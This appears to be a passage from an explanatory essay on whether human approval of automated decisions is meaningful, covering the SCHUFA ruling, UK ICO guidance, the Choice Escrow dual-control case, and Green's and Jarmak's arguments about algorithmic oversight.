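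The reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic behind the score. The bank might have that duty but would generally lack the information, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

SCHUFA's credit score was formally advice to the bank, which was the approver. The CJEU treated the score as a decision in its own right because of its effect on applicants. It did not rule that bank staff had approved the scores without thinking, and it did not ban credit scoring. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

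The judgment leaves companies unsure how closely they may follow a score. The result depends on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Even a fixed percentage would not show whether a lender's staff were checking the scores, for the same reason that an approval rate does not.

### What regulators count as meaningful involvement

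The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22 as Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

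This definition makes it harder to avoid the rules by adding a person who does nothing. But the same reform made fully automated decisions easier to justify. The ICO describes a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Special conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

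| Rule | Can the machine's decision take effect before a person approves it? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | Yes |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | No, two people must confirm the match first, unless the use is exempt |
| GDPR Article 22, no exception | No, if it significantly affects a person |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | Yes, but the person can obtain human intervention |
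| UK rules since February 2026 | Usually yes, with a similar right |

Human involvement is meaningful only if the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A recruiter who can only reinstate candidates after the software has rejected them would not qualify. The involvement must also be "active and genuine".

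Many employers seem to fall short of what the law requires. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, the ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) also cited evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance may still change, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described it as forthcoming in mid-November.

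The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that the authorities will test whether human review is real, regardless of what employers call their tools.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. Uber had built its own system, and *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) notes that it still owed people meaningful human involvement. The AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that develop a system and those that use it, but Article 22 does not make that distinction.

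The American campaign group EPIC objects that the ICO's guidance covers an "extremely narrow" set of decisions, those with serious effects and no meaningful human involvement. The objection applies to the whole approach. If an employer adds a recruiter to the process and the regulator accepts the recruiter's part as meaningful, rejected candidates lose the safeguards for automated decisions. They may gain little in return if the recruiter seldom disagrees with the software.

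### Who bears the loss when a customer declines approval

The law can also encourage human approval steps without requiring them, by leaving the loss with whoever declined to use one. This happened to Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held buyers' money until property sales closed.

Choice's bank, BancorpSouth, offered maker-checker approval, which it called "dual control", with a separate login for each employee. Choice declined and signed a waiver. It also declined a daily limit on transfers. In November 2009, a Choice manager read about a scam that stole bank logins and asked whether the bank could block foreign transfers. The bank said it could not and recommended dual control again. The manager refused because one employee was often alone in the office.

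A virus later gave a thief an employee's login and let the thief imitate the employee's computer. On 17 March 2010, the thief sent $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. The payment's description was "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that handled property sales. The BancorpSouth employees who handled such orders were responsible only for routing them, and nobody had asked them to check the payments.

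American states use Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, to decide whether a business or its bank bears such losses. The bank normally pays for an unauthorised transfer. The customer bears the loss instead if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed the agreed procedure in good faith. The requirement of reasonableness is also met if the customer refused a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under a different one.

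In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Choice had to bear the loss. The judges were not persuaded that the company had too few staff to have one employee enter a payment and another approve it. One could enter it in the morning and the other approve it in the afternoon, and Choice could have authorised more people. The employee who was often alone had no authority to send payments anyway.

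Choice also argued that the bank should have had a person review every payment for irregularities. The court rejected this as a general requirement and accepted evidence that such review would be impracticable for a bank with about 400,000 checking account customers.

The court reasoned that two employees of one company were unlikely to fall for the same scam. This may be too optimistic when colleagues receive the same emails and training. But dual control also had an advantage if only one employee was fooled, because a payment entered by a thief with one login would have appeared in the queue as a pending order that nobody at Choice recognised.

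A company that turned down dual control and let an AI agent pay invoices alone could be in a worse legal position than Choice. An outsider stole Choice's money, whereas this company would have authorised the agent to pay. Under Article 4A, customers bear the loss from payments they authorised. If the agent paid a forged invoice, the bank could therefore argue that the company had authorised the payment, without having to defend its security procedure. The Eighth Circuit did not consider such a case.

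### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) uses a survey of 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents to argue that requiring a person's involvement could make matters worse if it reassures everyone without catching mistakes. Of these documents, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 relied on human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input.

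Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies expected. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Many policies recommend explaining how an algorithm reached its result, but these explanations can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

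Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a person's involvement is not meaningful. Green objects that more overrides would not solve the problem, because people's overrides tend to make decisions worse. He argues that the agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs constant correction.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because there is no reason to use the score if it must not change any sentence, and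 the court's doubts about its quality still matter if it may.

The rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

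The EU's two-person rule might have led a second officer to reject the Detroit match, but the rule allows exemptions for police. Even without the exemptions, the rule would not satisfy Green, who thinks police should not use facial recognition at all and that better checking would only make the technology harder to argue against. That conclusion rests on a view about civil liberties, so someone could reject it and still accept his evidence that people oversee algorithms badly.

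Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with experiments showing that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Green does not propose removing people from decisions, but he would make approval an enforced precondition for adopting a system instead of relying on an employee to catch each of its mistakes.

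Some of his evidence favors human oversight. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by an algorithm that scored reports of neglect. The survey also covers policies for government use of algorithms, where the overseer often has to judge a prediction.

### When an approver can check the exact action

The strongest reply builds on this last point. Jarmak argues that Green's conclusion does not extend to every kind of approval, because some approvers can check the facts before they decide. A programmer reviewing code can read the exact change, run tests, examine its history and delay it until the answers are satisfactory, whereas a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. A finance manager is closer to the programmer, since a phone call can establish whether a supplier has really changed banks.

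Evidence from airports supports the reply. Screeners can open a suspicious bag and keep it off the plane, and in covert tests at one European airport they found 79% of the prohibited items. But the people in Anthropic's experiment could also read the exact command and refuse it with one click, and only 13.6% did. People who can verify and stop an action can approve well, but they may still not check it.

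Jarmak does not claim that it does, and agrees with Green that an organisation relying on approvers should have to prove that approval works. The organisation has to test whether those particular people, with the information and time they have, can catch the mistakes they are meant to catch.

The same test applies after an incident, when organisations often blame whoever clicked "approve". Jarmak argues that people should be responsible only for what they can control, which requires authority, information, suitable tools and enough time. If an approver lacks one of these, the organisation should supply it or move the responsibility to someone who has all four. To check, it should have approvers try to stop an action using their own logins, because an administrator's account may have powers that theirs lack.

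By this standard, it was reasonable for the court to make Choice Escrow bear the loss, because the company knew about dual control, could have switched it on and chose not to. A finance manager who approves a forged invoice may have had much less control over the outcome. Before disciplining the manager, the employer should find out whether the manager could see the original email, had time to phone the supplier, and could have kept the money in the bank by refusing.
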